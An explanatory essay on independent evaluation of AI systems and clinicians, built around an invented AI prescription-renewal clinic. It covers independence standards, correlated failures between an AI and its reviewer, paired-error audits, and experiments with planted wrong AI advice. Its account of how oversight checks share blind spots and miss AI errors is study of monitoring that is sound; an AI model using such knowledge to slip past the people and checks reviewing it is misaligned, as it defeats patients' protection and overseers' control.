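# Independent evaluators in AI and clinical oversight: why they are kept separate from the systems and clinicians they assess, and how far that separation can go

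## Two kinds of check, and what independence means

People check the work of clinicians and AI systems in two main ways. A supervisor or monitoring software can review each decision as it is made, or a separate body can periodically test the whole operation against written standards. Medicine, spaceflight and, more recently, AI development use both. People in all these fields have argued over how separate the second kind of checker must be, who should pay for it, and whether it finds anything the first kind misses. The terms they use come from several professions, so an invented example helps to show how they fit together.

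### A clinic that renews prescriptions

A clinic buys an AI system from a vendor to handle repeat prescriptions. When a patient asks for another 90 days of a drug, the AI reads the patient's record and recommends renewing or refusing. A physician sees the recommendation and the record on one screen, and nothing reaches the pharmacy without her approval. Once a year, an outside body tests the AI and physicians together. Its staff run a few thousand made-up patients through the system, pull a sample of the past year's real renewals, and compare the results with criteria they published beforehand.

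The physician's approval is *operational review*, in which people or software within the workflow check individual outputs or decisions while the work is under way. A program that blocked every renewal above a maximum dose would count too. The yearly test is *periodic standards-based assessment*, which means testing or inspecting a system, clinician or institution at intervals against criteria fixed in advance. The *evaluator* is whoever carries out an assessment and reports a judgment. The criteria need to be fixed in advance because an evaluator who chose the pass mark after seeing the results could pass anybody. In ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, an audit likewise starts from requirements that someone has already defined.

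The physician can stop a bad renewal on the day it comes up, while the outside body may not be back for eleven months. But the physician sees too few renewals to notice a pattern easily. Suppose the AI wrongly renews a blood thinner in one request out of 200, always for patients whose kidneys are failing. A physician who signs 20 blood-thinner renewals a month will see about one such mistake a year, and even if she catches it, she will probably treat it as a one-off. An outside body that runs 2,000 such requests through the system, with the same mix of patients, can expect about ten mistakes, all involving failing kidneys, which would suggest a fault in the system.

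Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same distinction in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. In what they call real-time oversight, a person halts or overrides single outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. In systemic oversight, someone watches aggregate data over days or weeks to retrain or redesign the system. But their example of a systemic overseer is the system's own designer, so looking for patterns and coming from outside are separate properties, and evidence that one helps does not by itself show that the other does. The yearly test happens to combine them. The clinic could instead look for patterns without any independence by auditing its own renewals every quarter, or a pharmacist from another company could vet every renewal one by one.

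Doctronic launched a real service like the one in the example, an AI prescription renewal service in Utah, in January 2026. The state describes its terms in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. In the first phase, a licensed practitioner must authorise every request. The company sends the state monthly reports, and a third party has red-teamed the system, meaning it attacked the system to look for weaknesses. According to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, the plan is for physicians to review the AI's output in real time for the first 250 patients and retrospectively for the next 1,000. The retrospective review falls somewhere between the two kinds of check, because a physician still reads individual cases but too late to stop any of the renewals.

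Now let something go wrong in the invented clinic. A patient on a blood thinner develops a bleeding stomach ulcer. A hospital in another town treats it, and its letter never reaches the clinic. The AI finds five years of steady doses and recommends renewal. The physician reads the same five years, with "renew" already at the top of her screen, and approves. Two checks took place, and the patient had the protection of roughly one. This is *correlated failure*: two checks being wrong on the same cases more often than chance would predict. (Probability theory gives the idea an exact form.)

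There are two separate causes here, and they need different remedies. The incomplete record would have misled even a physician who had never seen the AI's answer. Seeing the answer first can mislead a physician even when the record is complete, because people tend to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it, which psychologists call automation bias. The clinic could address the second cause by hiding the recommendation until the physician has written down her own view, but the letter would still be missing from the record.

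An AI and the clinician checking it could plausibly make the same mistake. Alan Smith, a family physician who heads Utah's medical licensing board, pointed out in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions* (2026) that Doctronic's list of 190 renewable drugs includes blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops an ulcer. He also said he often finds that a patient's history has changed after six months. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reports that Doctronic has analysed the cases in which its system and the supervising clinicians disagreed, and rated none of them above "minor-to-moderate risk". That analysis is useful, but it leaves out any renewal that the AI and the clinician both got wrong in the same way, because it covers only disagreements.

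An outside body does better than the first two checks only if it has something they lacked, such as the hospital's discharge data. If its staff only sample the clinic's records, they will approve the ulcer patient a third time. This raises the question of what the outside body should be independent in.

### Technical, managerial and financial independence

Engineers who check safety-critical software, an activity they call independent verification and validation (IV&V), define independence in the most detail. NASA's *IV&V Overview* defines verification as checking whether a team is building the product right, and validation as checking whether it is building the right product. In the clinic, verification would establish that the AI follows the renewal rules, and validation that patients are safe under those rules. The usual reference is standard 1012 of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics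 Engineers, which now has a newer edition (IEEE, 2025). The 2004 edition (IEEE, 2005) splits independence into three parts, which NASA's verification programme also uses.

*Technical independence* requires that the checkers did not help develop the software. They should also form their own understanding of the problem and use their own test tools. In the clinic, the evaluator writes its own test patients and gets dispensing records directly from pharmacies. It would lose technical independence by rerunning the vendor's test suite, because anything the vendor forgot to test would stay untested. When separate tools cost too much, IEEE allows sharing if the checkers first test the shared tool for errors that could hide errors in the product. An evaluator that had to use the clinic's record software could plant a few records with known drug conflicts and see whether they show up.

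*Managerial independence* means that the checkers belong to a separate organisation and control the scope and reporting of their work. They decide which parts to examine, which techniques to use, when to test and which problems to pursue. They report their findings to the developers and the managers above them at the same time, without needing the developers' approval. For example, the clinic's evaluator can insist on testing blood thinners even if the clinic would prefer hay-fever tablets, and can choose the week of the test. Its report reaches the clinic's board and the vendor on the same day, without edits by the vendor.

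*Financial independence* means that an organisation other than the developer controls the checkers' budget. IEEE wants to prevent anyone from diverting the money, or using it to pressure the checkers, before they have finished. If the clinic pays for the yearly test out of its general budget, it might cut the test from 2,000 blood-thinner cases to 200 after a bad quarter. At one error in 200 cases, the expected number of mistakes in the test would fall from ten to one. Paying for the test from a state fund that the clinic does not control would prevent this.

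An evaluator can have some of these parts of independence without the others. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) describes a safety office at the Johnson Space Center that was managerially independent because it reported to the centre's director rather than to the Shuttle programme. But it was not financially independent, since part of its funding for this work came from that programme. Today a central directorate at NASA funds the verification programme, although NASA notes that projects may also pay for services directly.

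IEEE grades five common arrangements on each part as rigorous, conditional or minimal. The last column of the table adds a clinical version of each arrangement.

| Form | Technical | Managerial | Financial | In the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous | The state hires a testing body with its own staff and budget |
| Modified | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous | The hospital group that manages the AI project also hires the testers, who report to it |
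| Integrated | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous | State-funded testers sit in on the vendor's design reviews and comment on drafts |
| Internal | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | The vendor's own quality department tests the AI |
| Embedded | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Vendor staff work beside the engineers and confirm that they followed procedure |

The word "embedded" has a different meaning in the table than in AI policy, where an "embedded evaluator" is an outsider who works inside an AI company with access to its staff, systems and records. Such an evaluator is closer to the table's integrated form than to its embedded form, in which the checkers are the developer's own employees.

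The grades are judgments on which experts differ. IEEE rates the modified form as technically and financially rigorous because the testers have their own staff and a separate budget. Twelve years earlier, the National Research Council had found the technical independence of much the same arrangement incomplete, because testers and developers took direction and funding from the same organisation.

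Full separation, the top row of the table, has drawbacks as well as benefits. The US Air Force told the National Research Council that its independent teams found errors that would otherwise have been missed, and that the presence of a capable team gave developers a reason to take more care. It had also found that the further a team was from daily work, the longer its findings took to reach the people who could act on them. In the clinic's case, a tester who attends the vendor's design reviews can flag the kidney problem before release, while a fully separate tester may not find it until the following spring.

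### Independence in fact and in appearance

Auditors of accounts and public programmes add a distinction that the engineers' scheme lacks. *Independence*, part of the US Government Accountability Office's (GAO's) auditing standards, separates independence of mind, also called independence in fact, from independence in appearance. An auditor has independence of mind if nothing is compromising her professional judgment. She has independence in appearance if a reasonable and informed third party, knowing the relevant circumstances and any safeguards, would have no reason to conclude that her integrity, objectivity or scepticism had been compromised.

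Suppose the lead tester's brother is a senior manager at the AI vendor. She may still grade the system fairly, in which case she is independent in fact. Patients can't know that, but they can see that her brother works for the vendor, and the auditors' rules are built around what outsiders can see. GAO's *Updating Government Auditing Standards* gives the example that someone enrolled in a federal loan programme should not audit it. By the same reasoning, a tester whose own prescriptions go through a clinic's AI should leave that clinic to a colleague.

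GAO lists seven kinds of threat to independence, and each could arise in the clinic. The testing body might earn most of its income from the clinic (self-interest) or have helped to write the renewal rules that it now grades (self-review). Its lead tester might have decided years ago that AI should not prescribe (bias), or have worked happily with the clinic's manager for a decade (familiarity). The clinic might threaten to hire someone else if the report is harsh (undue influence). A tester might have a vote on the clinic's board (management participation), or answer to the official whose department runs the clinic (structural). Bias is the interesting threat here because a tester could have her own methods, management and money and still have made up her mind before she arrived.

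GAO requires an auditor to be independent of the party responsible for what the auditor examines, but not of the party that asked for the audit. An evaluator may therefore work for the state that ordered the test, so long as it is independent of the clinic.

### First, second and third parties

A third set of terms, from ISO, classifies assessments by who performs them. A *first-party* assessment comes from the organisation that provides the thing being assessed, or that is itself being assessed. A *second-party* assessment comes from someone with a user's interest in the thing being assessed, such as a buyer. A *third-party* assessment comes from someone who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in it.

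If the clinic hires a consultant to audit its renewals but controls the consultant's work, ISO still counts the audit as first-party. ISO's examples of second parties include regulators who enforce consumer-protection law, because they represent users' interests. The label also depends on what is being assessed. The clinic is acting as a customer when it tests the vendor's AI before buying it, so that test is second-party, but a test by the same staff of the clinic's own renewal service, including its physicians, is first-party.

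A "third-party" evaluator may be less independent than the term suggests. ISO defines independence as freedom from another's control or authority, and the definition doesn't mention who pays. A testing body funded by fees from the clinics it tests can therefore qualify, even though the engineers would ask who controls its budget and the auditors would ask how much of its income comes from each client.

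### Degree, and competence

These professions all treat independence as a matter of degree. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales warns in its ethics code (ICAEW, 2006) that the word "independence" alone may mislead, since nobody is free of all economic, financial and other relationships. The clinic's evaluators, for example, may have trained at the same medical schools as its physicians. The accountants weigh how significant a tie is, and GAO asks auditors to reduce threats to "an acceptable level" where they cannot remove them.

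Independence also depends on which two parties are involved. According to Ghanem (2026) in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an article on AI models that write, protect and attack software, a checker may be independent of one builder but not of another. On this view, a physician who reads the AI's verdict before forming her own is no longer independent of the AI, whoever employs her. Two organisations can be separate in methods, management and money and still share blind spots if both license the same underlying model. If the clinic's evaluator grades its test cases with a model related to the AI that made the recommendations, it could meet all three of the engineers' requirements and still overlook the same patients as that AI. Ghanem calls the article's central claim, that models from one source fail together across all three jobs, a hypothesis that nobody has yet measured directly.

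Separation can also make an evaluator less competent. In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration acknowledged that insiders have better access to the relevant material, warned that they may also be more forgiving, and called for both internal and independent evaluation. Outsiders have to make up for the missing access with knowledge of the field, which they do not always have. In Utah, a five-member board of AI specialists oversees the Doctronic programme, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that none of the five is a doctor. Members of the state's medical licensing board learned of the programme from the news, and in March 2026 eleven of them asked the state to halt it. Zach Boyd, who heads Utah's AI office, said that the system had so far been too cautious if anything, often passing uncontroversial decisions to doctors. Several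 drugs have come off the programme's list in response to safety concerns. Boyd may well be right about the caution, but AI specialists can be fully separate from the company and still need a physician to tell them which drugs should never have been on the list.

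## When two checks fail together: the probability theory

In the invented clinic, the AI and the physician both approved a blood thinner for a patient with a bleeding ulcer, because neither had the hospital's letter. To judge what a second check is worth, the clinic needs to know how often both are wrong on the same request. It can find this by multiplying their error rates only if the physician is equally likely to be wrong on requests the AI gets wrong and on those it gets right. In that case, if each is wrong on one request in ten, both should be wrong on one in a hundred.

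### The double-fault formula

Let a be the share of cases on which one check is wrong, and b the share on which the other is wrong. The *double-fault rate* is the share on which both are wrong, and for independent checks it equals ab. The correlation coefficient r measures how far a real pair departs from that. To get r, take the double-fault rate, subtract ab, and divide by √(a(1−a)b(1−b)). The divisor is the product of the two checks' standard deviations, if each check scores 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right. Rearranging gives the formula:

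double-fault rate = ab + r√(a(1−a)b(1−b))

When r is zero, the probability that both checks are wrong is ab. When a and b are equal, an r of 1 means the two checks are wrong on exactly the same cases, so the second adds nothing.

Even when the correlation between two checks is small, multiplying their error rates becomes a less reliable estimate of how often both fail as the individual checks get better. If r is 0.1 and each check is wrong on 10% of cases, both will be wrong on 1.9%, about twice the 1% that independence would give. If each is wrong on only 1% of cases, both will be wrong on 0.109%, about eleven times the 0.01% that independence would give.

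### The paired-error audit

Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, want every hospital to measure this overlap on its own cases before it adopts a language model. In their *paired-error audit*, a clinician works through each case unaided and writes down a diagnosis and a plan. The hospital then runs a fixed version of the model on the same information. It scores both answers against a reference standard, meaning a set of answers that it has agreed in advance to treat as correct. Each case falls into one of four cells, which they illustrate with invented results for 1,000 cases:

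| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 (shared success) | 60 (substitution risk) |
| Clinician wrong | 80 (rescue potential) | 15 (common-mode failure) |

"Rescue potential" covers cases where the model could correct the clinician's mistake, and "substitution risk" covers cases where she could replace her right answer with the model's wrong one. Overall accuracy doesn't show the difference, because two models can both be 90% accurate while one makes the same mistakes as the clinicians and the other is right where they are wrong.

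In the example, the clinician is wrong on 95 cases (9.5%) and the model on 75 (7.5%). If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.095 × 0.075, or 0.71% of cases, which is about seven in 1,000. The audit has fifteen, or 2.1 times as many. The formula gives r = (0.015 − 0.0071) / 0.077, or about 0.10. At these error rates, even this small correlation roughly doubles the number of patients for whom both checks fail. The second check is still worth having, because the model was right on 80 of the clinician's 95 mistakes. That is 84%, compared with the 92.5% expected if the errors were independent.

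Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital might reject a model if the double-fault rate is more than 1.2 times ab, with a lower limit for cases that could end in serious harm. In the example, the limit is about 0.86%. The model fails because the entire 95% confidence interval for the double-fault rate, 0.9% to 2.5%, is above that limit.

Passing is much harder, because double faults are rare. By their calculation, a pair of checks whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. For the whole confidence interval to lie below the limit, a 1,000-case audit can contain at most two double faults, but independent checks would produce about seven. With 20,000 cases, the maximum rises to 145, and independent checks would produce about 142. A 1,000-case audit may therefore be large enough to show that two checks fail together, but it is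 far too small to rule that out.

Amoei and colleagues recommend that hospitals repeat the audit after every material change to the model, though few could easily assemble 20,000 cases with an agreed right answer for each. Repeating it is worthwhile because an update can make a model more accurate while increasing double faults, the cases that both the model and the clinician get wrong. Suppose an update cut the model's errors in 1,000 cases from 75 to 50, but the clinician also got 25 of those 50 wrong. The model's accuracy would rise by 2.5 percentage points, while double faults would rise from 15 to 25. Researchers have compared the errors of clinicians and models on written test cases, but Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published the four numbers for its own cases.

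### Why separately built checks make the same mistakes

Software engineers met this problem in the 1980s. Some hoped to make critical programs safer through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and the outputs are combined by vote. The expected benefit depends on the teams making mistakes independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further cases and compared the results with those of a 28th, the "gold" program, which they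 trusted to be right.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. The common faults in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities, so shared classes don't explain them. Some came from natural misunderstandings of geometry. For example, a program can test whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot to check for 180 degrees. Even the most experienced real-time programmer in the group wrote a program with several faults that others had too.

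Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of inaccuracy in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, agree that the experiment resoundingly rejected the idea that the programs fail independently. They add that three programs voting together were on average about ten times as reliable as a single program, though some trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs. A second or third opinion therefore usually helps, but nobody can calculate how much by multiplying the separate failure probabilities. Ghanem reports that two teams repeated the experiment in 2026 with AI coding agents and also found that failures were far from independent.

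A clue to the cause lay in a questionnaire. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem they had found hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already built a theory on the idea that some inputs are hard for everybody. They give each input x a difficulty θ(x), the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on it. On any one input, two programs from isolated teams fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². The double-fault rate is the average of θ² over all inputs, and the average of a square always equals the square of the average plus the variance:

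double-fault rate = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

People who multiply the two checks' failure rates get the square of the average. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard, which, as far as anyone can tell, is not true of any real task.

Suppose two physicians at the clinic vet every renewal without seeing each other's answers. On nine-tenths of the requests, each is wrong 1% of the time. In the remaining tenth, an important letter is missing from the record, and each physician is wrong 41% of the time. Each has an overall error rate of 5%, so multiplying the two rates gives 25 double faults in 10,000 requests. The theory gives 169, nearly all of them among the patients with missing letters. The figure would be the same if the physicians worked in different cities for different employers. Managerial and financial independence can keep two checkers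 from influencing each other, but it doesn't prevent the extra 144 double faults, which occur because the same requests are hard for both physicians.

### Checks that differ on purpose

Choosing checks that have difficulty with different inputs can make joint failure less likely. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the theory to teams that deliberately use different methods, each with its own difficulty function. A covariance then replaces the variance in the formula. It measures how far the inputs that are hard for one method are also hard for the other, and unlike a variance, it can be negative. When it is negative, the pair fails together less often than independent checks would.

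A pharmacist who works from hospital discharge data could replace one of the two physicians. She has the missing letters but can't see the clinic's own blood tests, so she is wrong 41% of the time on a different tenth of the requests and 1% of the time on the rest. Her overall error rate is also 5%. Yet she and the remaining physician are both wrong on only 9 requests in 10,000, compared with 25 for independent checks and 169 for the two physicians.

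*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) reports a milder version of this in an experiment on railway signalling. Students looked for eight planted faults in each of two programs, some by reading the code and others by running tests. In one program, the readers missed 44% of the faults on average and the testers 49%. If those misses were independent, a reader and a tester together would miss 21.7%. But the two groups tended to miss different faults. For example, 94% of the testers missed one fault that only 15% of the readers missed. From the miss rates for each fault, the researchers calculated that a reader and a tester would together miss 17.9%. Two readers would miss 25.3%, even though reading was the better method on its own. In the other program, the mixed pair would miss slightly more than independence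 predicts (19.9% against 19.4%), but still less than two readers would.

A clinic shouldn't count on two checks failing together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project, and they warned that a very different method can still be a poor choice if it is much less accurate. Keeping teams apart also has drawbacks. They reported that Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 airliner because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, and that communication protects against mistakes in the requirements.

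Still, when two methods are about equally good, using both is better than using either one twice. This is the mathematical argument for what engineers call technical independence. An evaluator that has its own board and funding but relies on the clinic's records and methods is more like the second physician than the pharmacist.

### What a periodic assessment can add

An everyday reviewer could also have different information, so the pharmacist's advantage isn't limited to outside evaluators. But a yearly test has some advantages that are hard to get in daily work. The biggest is that the evaluator can know the right answers.

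In daily work, a disagreement between the clinician and the model is often the only sign that either is wrong. Suppose the hospital investigates every disagreement in the 1,000 audited cases and fixes its cause. This eliminates the 140 errors made by only one of the two. The 15 double faults remain, assuming that the clinician and the model gave the same wrong answer each time. The two now agree on every case, each has an error rate of 1.5%, and r has risen from 0.10 to 1. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) reaches the same result for engineers who test two programs by comparing their outputs. In the worst case, where joint failures are always identical, the testing improves each program but leaves the pair no safer. Doctronic's analysis of disagreements in Utah likewise misses cases where both give the same wrong answer. An evaluator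 who wrote the test patients knows what should happen to each one, and can count the double faults directly.

Known answers also allow a simpler measure of dependence. Ghanem proposes dividing the rate at which a checker misses the system's real errors by the rate at which the checker misses errors from another source. A physician who overlooks 30% of the AI's own bad renewals, but only 10% of the bad renewals planted by an evaluator, has a ratio of 3, whereas independence would give a ratio of 1.

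An evaluator can also insist on *blinded review*, in which the reviewer sees neither the judgment under review nor any other reviewer's. Eckhardt and Lee's calculation assumes that checkers fail independently on any given case, and a physician who has already read the AI's answer doesn't meet even that condition. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, studied this problem in breast screening, where software marks suspicious areas on an X-ray for a human reader. If the reader searches the film alone before looking at the marks, the covariance formula can describe the two searches. If she looks at both together, what she notices may depend on what the software marked, and the formula no longer applies. They doubted that instructions alone would keep readers searching the film first. In a yearly test the evaluator can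 withhold the AI's answers, since no patient is waiting, though blinding won't supply a missing letter.

An evaluator also needs enough cases to observe rare failures. If a system fails on a share p of cases, the chance that n random cases contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a 1% failure rate, an evaluator therefore needs 299 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. It needs 598 at a rate of 1 in 200, and about 3,000 at 1 in 1,000. One failure is weak evidence of a pattern, and a 95% chance of seeing at least three at the 1% rate takes about 630 cases.

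These figures assume random sampling, but an evaluator who knows where to look needs far fewer cases. Suppose that patients with failing kidneys make up 1% of the clinic's blood-thinner requests and that the AI gets half of them wrong. The overall failure rate is 1 in 200, so the evaluator would need 598 random cases. Five cases with failing kidneys would give a 97% chance of seeing the fault. But people may behave differently when a test is full of difficult cases. Fewer than 1% of the women in a breast-screening programme have cancer, and Strigini and colleagues warn that a trial with a much higher proportion may distort how readers perform.

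No sample is large enough to measure the rarest failures. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. Prescription renewal needs far less reliability than that, so the clinic's evaluator can at least test for the faults that matter most.

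### How long a fault lasts

The great weakness of the outside evaluator is that it is usually somewhere else. Suppose that a fault appears at a random moment between assessments, which take place every T months, and that each assessment catches it with probability d. The next assessment is T/2 months away on average. Catching the fault takes 1/d assessments on average, so there are 1/d − 1 further intervals to wait through. Adding the two gives:

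average duration = T/2 + T(1/d − 1) = T(1/d − 1/2)

With yearly assessments and a d of 0.8, a fault lasts nine months on average. The next assessment comes after an average of six months, and assessments that miss the fault add an average of three more.

Nine months is probably optimistic, because the formula assumes that a fault is equally likely to be caught at every assessment. In their paper on fault detection, Littlewood and colleagues proved that repeated runs of the same check are independent only if all faults are equally hard to find. A fault that last year's test missed is probably hard to find, so this year's test will probably miss it too. Suppose that three-quarters of faults each have a 0.95 chance of being caught at each assessment, and the rest have a 0.35 chance. The average d is still 0.8, but the average duration rises to 12 months. Faults that the evaluator's method can't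 find at all will last until somebody else finds them.

Patients' safety in the meantime depends on everyday operational review. If the clinic handles 1,000 blood-thinner requests a month and the AI wrongly recommends renewal for five of them, it will make 45 bad recommendations over nine months. A physician who stops 80% of these will let nine through, while one who works from the same incomplete record as the AI and stops only 20% will let 36 through. With assessments every three months and the same d, the fault would last 2.25 months, and the AI would make about 11 bad recommendations instead of 45. Total harm is the harm per month, which operational review reduces, multiplied by the number of months, which periodic assessment limits. Improving either check therefore prevents more harm when the other is weak.

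Testing as often as possible is not necessarily best when the number of cases is limited. Suppose the evaluator can run only 2,000 random cases a year, and the fault shows up in 1 case out of 200. The table gives the average duration of the fault if the evaluator runs all the cases at once or spreads them over the year.

| Schedule | Cases per test | Duration if one failure exposes the fault | Duration if it takes three failures in one test |
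|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 2,000 | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| Quarterly | 500 | 1.8 months | 5.1 months |
| Monthly | 167 | 1.3 months | 18.7 months |

If one failure is enough to make the evaluator suspect a fault, frequent small tests are easily the best choice. But people tend to dismiss a single bad renewal as a one-off. If the evaluator suspects a fault only after three failures in the same test, monthly testing becomes the worst choice, because a batch of 167 cases will contain three failures only about one time in twenty.

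A running total from month to month would solve this, and continuous sampling would then beat the yearly test. But somebody has to establish which renewals were errors before the total can count them. In daily work that information often comes late, as when the patient with the ulcer turns up at a hospital in another town. The case for periodic assessment therefore depends more on known answers and pooled cases than on the interval itself, and a clinic that could get both continuously would have less need of the yearly visit.

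An evaluator can also test each new version of the AI before release, which removes the six-month wait to detect any fault that arrives with an update. It still needs regular assessments or continuous monitoring to catch faults that develop while the software stays the same, for instance when the mix of patients changes or physicians get used to deferring to the AI.

### When the evaluator uses the same reference standard

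This arithmetic assumes that the evaluator recognises failures. Suppose its right answers come from a panel of physicians who reread the clinic's own records, and the panel also misses the ulcer. It would then score both the AI and the physician as correct. If ten of the 845 shared successes in the audit were like this, the true double-fault rate would be 2.5%, which is 2.8 times the rate expected under independence, rather than 2.1 times. A larger sample wouldn't help, because the panel could review 20,000 such patients and record no failures.

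Knight and Leveson had the same problem with their gold program, because a mistake common to all 28 programs would have gone undetected. They thought this very unlikely, and said it would only strengthen their conclusion that programs fail together. But when an evaluator declares a system safe, every hidden error counts against that conclusion.

A common standard can even make failures overlap more. Popov and Littlewood showed that two programs written separately by the same method are, on average, more likely to fail together after passing one shared set of tests than after passing separate sets of the same size. Something similar could happen to vendors who all prepare for one published examination, because each would fix the faults the exam covers and leave the rest. But Popov and Littlewood don't conclude that separate tests are always better. If tests are expensive to write and cheap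 to run, it may be best to run them all on both programs, because removing more faults from each can outweigh the loss of diversity.

The evaluator needs fixed criteria to stop it from moving the pass mark, so it can't avoid the problem by dropping them. It could publish the criteria, keep the test cases private, and compare some of its "right answers" with evidence that neither the clinic nor the panel produced, such as hospital discharge data. That would catch the patient with the ulcer, but not a mistake in the criteria themselves, because, as Ghanem argues, no check against a specification can establish that the specification is right. If the clinic's renewal rules didn't mention ulcers, an evaluator testing the AI against them would give it full marks, and the fault would remain until someone with authority over the rules changed them.

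## Experiments on people who review work as it is done

Eckhardt and Lee's formula applies to checkers who work separately. In operational review they seldom do. For example, the clinic's physician reads "renew" at the top of her screen before she reads the record. Researchers have measured how much this affects clinicians' judgment by deliberately giving them wrong answers.

### Planted errors

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) regards an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest of these. In the experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and placed each one on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast X-ray looks. Every image came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was the output of a new AI product, but the AI was simulated. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build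 trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was right, the three groups did about equally well. Experience made a difference only when the suggestion was wrong, and even the most experienced radiologists then misjudged more than half of the mammograms. Applying the double-fault formula to these figures gives a correlation between wrong suggestions and wrong readings of roughly 0.4 for the very experienced radiologists and 0.6 for the inexperienced ones. The correlation was 0.10 in the invented audit by Amoei and colleagues, where clinician and model worked separately.

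The table compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done with no suggestion. Part of the drop may be the loss of a helpful hint. Sánchez describes another experiment that does include an unaided comparison. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% when they read alone and 39% when they read with the AI. The AI had not labeled these breasts healthy, but the lack of a prompt seems to have been enough to make the readers miss more cancers. If the clinic installed a program that flagged dangerous renewals, its physicians might look less carefully at the unflagged renewals.

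It is unclear how far experience protects a reviewer. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans, some of which carried false AI findings. Inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 when it showed a false finding. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings under both conditions. This is encouraging, but 30 readings are too few to establish that experts are immune, and the experts in Dratsch's study were clearly affected.

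*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan that later appeared in NEJM AI (2026). All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received the recommendations unaltered. For the other group, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

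The physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and those with flawed advice 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group. These averages cover all six vignettes, including three on which both groups had sound advice, so the loss on the other three was probably about twice as large. Use of the model was optional. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of each group used it.

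Every physician in the trial had taken the course, so the trial shows that the course wasn't enough, but not whether it helped at all. It also doesn't show whether flawed advice is worse than none, because the comparison group received good advice.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians worked through six vignettes with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Some also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and, for each case, a traffic light based on the average rating from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), presumably because the light could show them which cases to check closely. But planted errors are a favourable test of the light,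 because nothing in particular would make the three models share them. If ChatGPT made a mistake by itself, the three models might well make it too, and the light would be green.

These effects also occur with advice attributed to people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell about equally in both cases.

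### Right answers that reviewers turn down

Reviewers also make the opposite mistake. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, summarises a study in which Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard gave AI assistance to 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. By one standard measure the AI alone was better than 78% of them, yet its help did not make them more accurate on average. Rajpurkar attributed this to the radiologists giving its output too little weight. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult vignettes, physicians without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

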